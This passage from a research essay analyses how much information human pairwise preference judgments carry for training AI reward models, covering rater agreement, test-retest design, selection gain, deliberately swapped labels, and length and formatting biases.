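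Raters' standards can drift without training. One of the two researchers in the study of "rather than" reported that reading many examples had made them better at noticing some uses. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 least stable people, a model trained on one session usually got worse at predicting later choices as more comparisons passed. According to Markiewicz and colleagues, Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues observed in 2023 that people who label hate speech agree less with their earlier labels as time passes.

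Fading memory would produce the same decline, so a drop in self-agreement from one day to three weeks isn't enough to tell whether raters changed their minds or only forgot what they had said.

### A design that could settle the question

A useful experiment would use the same comparisons to measure how often raters disagree with each other and how often they reverse themselves. The comparisons would come from ordinary training data, without removing the close ones. For example, 100 raters could each judge 40 of 400 pairs, so that 10 raters judge each pair. Each rater would later see all 40 pairs again, hidden among new ones. A random half of the repeats would come later the same day and the rest three weeks later. In each half, the two responses would swap places in half of the pairs. Showing each pair to a rater only twice would limit what they can remember.

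Three comparisons would then answer different questions:

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| A rater's own repeats against other raters' choices | Lasting differences between people |
| Repeats in the same order against repeats in reverse order | Choices that depend on the screen |
| Repeats on the same day against repeats after three weeks | Memory, changed standards or both |

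For the comparison in the first row, a rater's first choice and their repeat are three weeks apart on half the pairs, so the researchers should compare it with other raters' choices that are equally far apart in time. They should also match the order of the responses in the same way. Otherwise, a change in everyone's standards or a shared preference for the response on the left could look like a difference between people.

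To separate the effects of memory from those of changed standards, the researchers could ask raters after each repeat whether they remembered the pair. Memory should raise agreement mainly on the pairs that raters recognise. Changed standards should shift choices in a consistent direction, such as towards shorter responses, on both repeated and new pairs.

Raters would need a tie option in both rounds, and researchers would have to count a change from a preference to a tie separately from a reversal. In the memory study, the way ties were counted could alone account for the difference between 68% and 83%. Adding background about the user to half of the prompts would show how many reversals come from reading an ambiguous request differently on different days.

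With 4,000 repeats, the standard error would be about 0.7 points for test-retest agreement near 75% and about 1.4 points for the difference between the two screen orders. Both would be somewhat larger in practice because each rater supplies 40 repeats. The experiment could still detect differences of four or five points, while the 75 repeats in the memory study could not reliably detect a difference of 15. It needs 8,000 judgments, which would cost $4,000 at 50 cents each. Comparisons that take ten minutes, as WebGPT's did, would cost many times more.

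## How much selection one comparison carries

A pairwise comparison without a tie option or a strength scale has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of selection. It provides less if the rater sometimes picks the worse response, and agreement rates allow an estimate of how much less.

### Bits in one judgment

Suppose that either response is equally likely to be the better one and that a judgment picks it with probability a. The information in the judgment is then

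information = 1 − H(a), where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

H is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains after the judgment. A rater who is always right leaves no uncertainty, so the judgment carries one bit. At 75% accuracy, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so the judgment carries 0.19 bits. That is far less than three quarters of a bit because a coin flip is already right half the time.

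The next table uses the accuracies that the equal-error formula gives for three agreement rates. Its last column substitutes the agreement rate for a.

| Agreement between raters | Accuracy if errors are equally likely on every pair | Bits about which response is better | Bits about what another rater would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 82% | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

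The third column holds only if a shared quality exists and raters make independent errors. The last column assumes only that both answers are about equally common, regardless of why raters disagree. One person's choice therefore gives very little information about the next person's, even in the projects with the best agreement.

The same formula applies to one person's repeated choices. The participants in the memory study who made the same choice 68% of the time would have picked the response they favoured 80% of the time, so each choice gave about 0.28 bits of information about their preference. If 13 or 14 of their mismatches were ties, as we would expect from the tie rate in the main study, the figure rises to about 0.55 bits.

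Each further vote on the same pair adds less information. At 84% accuracy, three votes on one pair carry 0.71 bits in total, because the second and third partly repeat the first. One vote on each of three pairs carries 1.09 bits in total. This supports the common practice of spending a fixed budget on new pairs, at least when the aim is to learn a shared quality.

### The quality gained from one choice

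Measuring a judgment in bits gives every error the same weight, whether the rater missed a small difference or a large one. A judgment can also be valued by how much better the chosen response is than one picked at random.

Personnel psychologists had the same problem with test scores. *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) defines selective efficiency as the gain in average score over random selection, divided by the gain from perfect selection. In its worked example, a yes-or-no predictor picks 12 of 51 cases. Those 12 average 4.91, compared with 4.00 for all 51 and 6.02 for the best 12, so the predictor's efficiency is 0.91/2.02, or 45%.

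If quality is normally distributed, a perfect judge who always picks the better of two random responses gains 0.56 standard deviations over the mean on average, according to the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022). A real judge gains a fraction of this. Hazel (1943), writing about choosing animals for breeding, gives the gain as the product of how strict the selection is, the correlation between the measure used and the true value, and the standard deviation of the true value.

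In the normal model, that correlation is √r, where r is the correlation between the gaps that two raters perceive.

| Agreement between raters | Accuracy | Bits | Share of the perfect judge's gain | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 72% | 0.14 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 78% | 0.24 | 77% | 0.43 |
| 73% | 80% | 0.28 | 81% | 0.46 |

A judgment that carries 0.28 bits out of a possible 1 thus secures 81% of the possible gain. This is partly because raters make most of their errors on pairs whose responses differ little in quality. At 73% agreement, raters pick the worse response on 20% of pairs, but those pairs account for only 9% of the total difference in quality.

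The gain from selection and the information in a judgment fall at different rates as raters become less accurate. In the equal-error model, where mistakes are as likely on large gaps as on small ones, a rater who picks the better response with probability a gets a share 2a − 1 of the gain from perfect selection. At 73% agreement between raters, that share is 68%, and the judgment carries 0.36 bits. Halving a rater's margin over chance halves the gain but removes about three quarters of the information.

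The gain is the relevant measure when a developer collects one judgment and shows a user the winner. Bits are closer to what matters when the developer wants to establish which of two models is better, because the number of judgments needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the raters' margin over chance. If the margin halves, the developer needs about four times as many judgments.

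### When half the pairs are guesses

These figures depend heavily on which pairs the raters get wrong. As an extreme case, suppose every rater is certain and right about half the pairs and flips a coin on the other half. Two raters agree on all of the first half and 50% of the second, so they agree on 75% overall.

The equal-error formula turns 75% agreement into 85% accuracy and 0.40 bits per judgment. Both figures are wrong. The raters' true average accuracy is 75%, and the information depends on what the developer knows:

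- If the developer knows which pairs are the guesses, half the judgments carry one bit and half carry none, for an average of 0.50.
- If the developer can't tell them apart, every label is simply right 75% of the time and carries 0.19 bits.

A tie button could show which judgments are guesses. If raters pressed it whenever they would otherwise guess, and only then, each judgment would carry 0.50 bits on average instead of 0.19. Asking a second rater about every pair would help much less. Matching votes are right 83% of the time and differing votes carry no information, so two votes together carry about 0.26 bits on average.

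Real raters probably don't know so exactly when they are guessing. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated their strong preferences often enough for each to carry about 0.38 bits, and their slight ones often enough for about 0.13. Recording the strength added almost nothing overall, since the average was 0.283 bits with it and 0.278 without it. This is a rough estimate from 75 repeats by ten people, and a larger study could find a greater benefit. Slight preferences are still worth keeping at 0.13 bits each, which fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that low-confidence labels improved their reward model.

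The quality gained in this example depends on why raters guess. If they guess because the two responses are equally good, they get the perfect judge's full gain. If they guess because they can't check a proof or follow a web link, the quality gaps on those pairs may be as large as on the others, in which case they get only half of it. The 81% in the normal model assumes the first explanation, so it would be too high for requests where one answer is badly wrong in a way raters can't see.

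### Training on labels swapped on purpose

Developers rarely use a single judgment. A reward model averages over thousands of them, which can recover a signal from weak labels. To measure how well this works, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. He then trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he left unchanged.

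He recorded two things. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model gives the chosen response the higher score. The reward margin is the average difference between the two scores. The margin fell to half its original size when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy changed much less:

| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's choice differs from the clean model's | Bits left in each label |
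|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 0.12 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | – | 0.07 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 0 |

The last column is calculated by starting from the 0.20 bits that 63% agreement implies for Anthropic's data and adding the swaps. With 30% of labels swapped, each label carries about 85% less information, but the model's accuracy falls by only 4.5 points. Random swaps below 50% don't change which response is more likely to win, so a model can still learn the same order from a large dataset, though the preferences it learns are weaker.

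With 50% of the labels swapped, the model was at chance, 17.4 points below its accuracy with clean labels. The fall of 4.5 points is therefore about a quarter of what the model gained from clean labels. A gap of 0.9 points would hardly prompt anyone to inspect the data, as Wu notes, although the model chose differently on one test pair in nine. Some of those changes might appear between any two training runs.

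The halved margin is weaker evidence of damage, because a reward model that fits its labels well should give smaller score differences when the labels are less reliable. For small gaps, the fitted difference is multiplied by about 1 − 2s, where s is the share of labels swapped. That factor is one half when 25% are swapped, and the two measured values fall on either side of it. A smaller margin can still matter, because developers usually weigh the reward against a penalty for moving far from the original model, and weaker rewards then change the model less.

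Wu estimates that Anthropic's labels contained 10–15% noise before he swapped any. That seems low if raters disagree only because one of them is wrong. Two raters who are each wrong 15% of the time would agree 74.5% of the time, but the reported agreement rate is 63%, which implies an error rate of about 25%. If 25% of the labels were wrong before the swaps, the margin halved when about 33% of all labels were wrong for the smaller model and 41% for the larger one.

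*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested the same question with a larger model and different data, training Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 after replacing some labels with random ones. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing 50% of the labels is roughly equivalent to reversing 25%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half random and 53.2% with all random. The tolerance for random error therefore doesn't seem limited to small models or Anthropic's data.

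This may not extend to training without a reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO got worse quickly as the share of flipped labels rose. The paper proposes estimating a separate flip probability for each pair instead of assuming one rate for the whole dataset.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose responses. A small Google model, Gemma-3n-E4B, generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected its highest-scoring response, which the reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored.

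Picking one of 64 responses takes six bits of selection, but each extra bit adds less than the one before. The blog post *The power of selection* (tsvibt, 2022) gives a formula under which the best of 64 normal draws is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, only about four times the 0.56 gained from the first bit. A reward model makes such a choice possible by combining many weak labels on other prompts.

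The pick from the clean model scored 0.335 higher than a random answer. With 50% of the labels swapped, the gain was about zero, as expected, because such labels contain no information about which response raters preferred. Less predictably, every damaged model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. A developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement even from the model that chose no better than chance.

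The clean reward model both made the clean picks and judged the results, so the 0.335 measures success by that model's own standard. Wu did not ask people whether they preferred the chosen answers, and he did not run reinforcement learning. The test does show that damage to the labels carries over to the responses a developer would select.

In a further experiment, Wu swapped labels only on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, and separately on the 30% with the largest. Swapping labels on the close pairs removed nearly all of the signal and changed the smaller model's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear pairs.

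Wu's result is compatible with the argument that errors on close pairs do little harm. That argument concerns noisy raters, who still pick the better response on a close pair slightly more than half the time. Wu reversed the labels on close pairs, which imitates a rater who consistently prefers the worse response. The result is therefore a warning about shared biases, which push many raters in the same direction when two responses are close in quality.

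The models trained on pure noise were also biased toward longer answers (rank correlation 0.39 between score and length). Even the clean model had a weak bias in this direction.

### Agreement on length and formatting

Two raters who both prefer longer answers will often agree, and each of their comparisons will select for length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for such influences in the PRISM ratings. They used 29,347 replies rated by 1,396 participants and compared each reply only with others to the same prompt, so differences between people or questions could not explain the results. They also controlled for which model wrote each reply and its position on the screen.

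| A reply that is one standard deviation higher in | Change in rating (points on a 1–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity of meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists, headings and bold text | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases that urge caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association, and no one had asked participants about it. Before rating any replies, participants said they cared most about replies being helpful and relevant, factual and informative, and well written. Longer replies seemed more factual and informative to them, but that impression was barely related to the density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how much specific information a reply contains. Participants may have believed they were rewarding facts when they were partly rewarding length.

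The association between length and preference doesn't prove that raters are biased. The median reply was 57 words, and at that length a longer reply may answer more of the question. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the replies were accurate, and nobody varied a reply's length while keeping its content fixed. The association was weaker, at 1.84 points, when participants compared two replies from the same model. Developers often collect training comparisons this way, so the preference for longer replies may be weaker in training data.

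The study also gives a rough estimate of how much agreement such features could produce. A simple formula based on the measured features, the model's identity, the position on screen and similarity to other participants' texts ranked pairs of replies as the participant did 65.8% of the time. If people departed from this formula independently, it alone would make two of them agree at least 55% of the time. Observed agreement is higher, so raters must share other reasons too. The formula also captures some real quality, because it uses the identity of the model that wrote the reply.

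In the normal model, a shared liking for something other than quality reduces the gain in quality as well as the accuracy of the judgments. If raters agree 73% of the time, and half of the variance they share comes from a liking for length unrelated to quality, one comparison gives 58% of the gain in quality a perfect judge would get, instead of 81%. It also gives 58% of the greatest possible gain in length.

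Selection also gains less when raters can judge only part of what makes a response good. The blog post by tsvibt works this out for a breeder who can measure only some of the genes that affect a trait. If those genes account for a fraction f of the variation, perfect selection on them gains √f times as much as perfect selection on all the genes. If style and clarity made up half the variation in the quality of responses and factual accuracy the other half, raters who couldn't judge accuracy might agree on every pair and still get only 71% of the possible gain. The gain would be smaller if clear answers tended to be less accurate than unclear ones.

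### What a comparison selects for under each view

In each of the three invented groups from the previous section, members agree 73% of the time, though the reasons differ between groups. A fourth group can represent judgments formed on the spot. Its members have no preference of their own, but each picks the longer response 84% of the time because length catches their attention.

| Group | Bits about the response most raters would choose | Bits about the response this rater lastingly prefers |
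|---|---|---|
| Error only | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Error and some differences in taste | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Differences in taste only | 0.36 | 1 |
| No preference, but a shared cue | 0.36 | 0 |

The first column is the same in every row because it depends only on how often raters agree. A developer who wants to predict the majority's choice can use it without knowing which view is right, but for any other purpose the reason for the disagreement matters.

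On the error view, one comparison selects for the quality that all raters are trying to judge and for any mistake they share. Independent errors average out over many comparisons, which is why Wu's reward models still worked with so many swapped labels. The 0.36 bits and the 81% of the gain are then fair estimates, apart from the effect of shared mistakes.

If people really differ in what they want, a comparison selects for what one person wanted from that request. It may carry close to one bit about that person's preference but only 0.16 bits about another person's. Pooling the choices selects for whatever wins most often and treats the minority's choices as noise. A developer could instead train on each person's own choices, but the gains have been small so far, including in *PRISM-X*. In the analysis of PRISM ratings, people differed in how much weight they gave to length, and if those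 weights are normally distributed, about nine in ten participants favoured longer replies. Yet the best use of personal information improved the prediction of their choices by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model trained on everyone's ratings improved it by 1.11 points.

On the third view, a comparison selects for whatever drew the rater's attention. If the rater was drawn to one side of the screen and the order is random, the comparison selects for nothing. If the rater was drawn to length or formatting, a reward model will learn to treat it as quality, and some of the 0.28 bits about a rater's own preference would be information about the answer's length or formatting.

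Chen and colleagues also found some support for this view. For most of the 12 features they measured, the weight given to a feature varied at least as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. Part of that variation has ordinary causes, since participants rewarded length more when they had written a long prompt or raised a controversial topic. Researchers could test this view directly by shortening the longer response in some pairs to the length of the other, without removing information, and counting how many raters change their choice.
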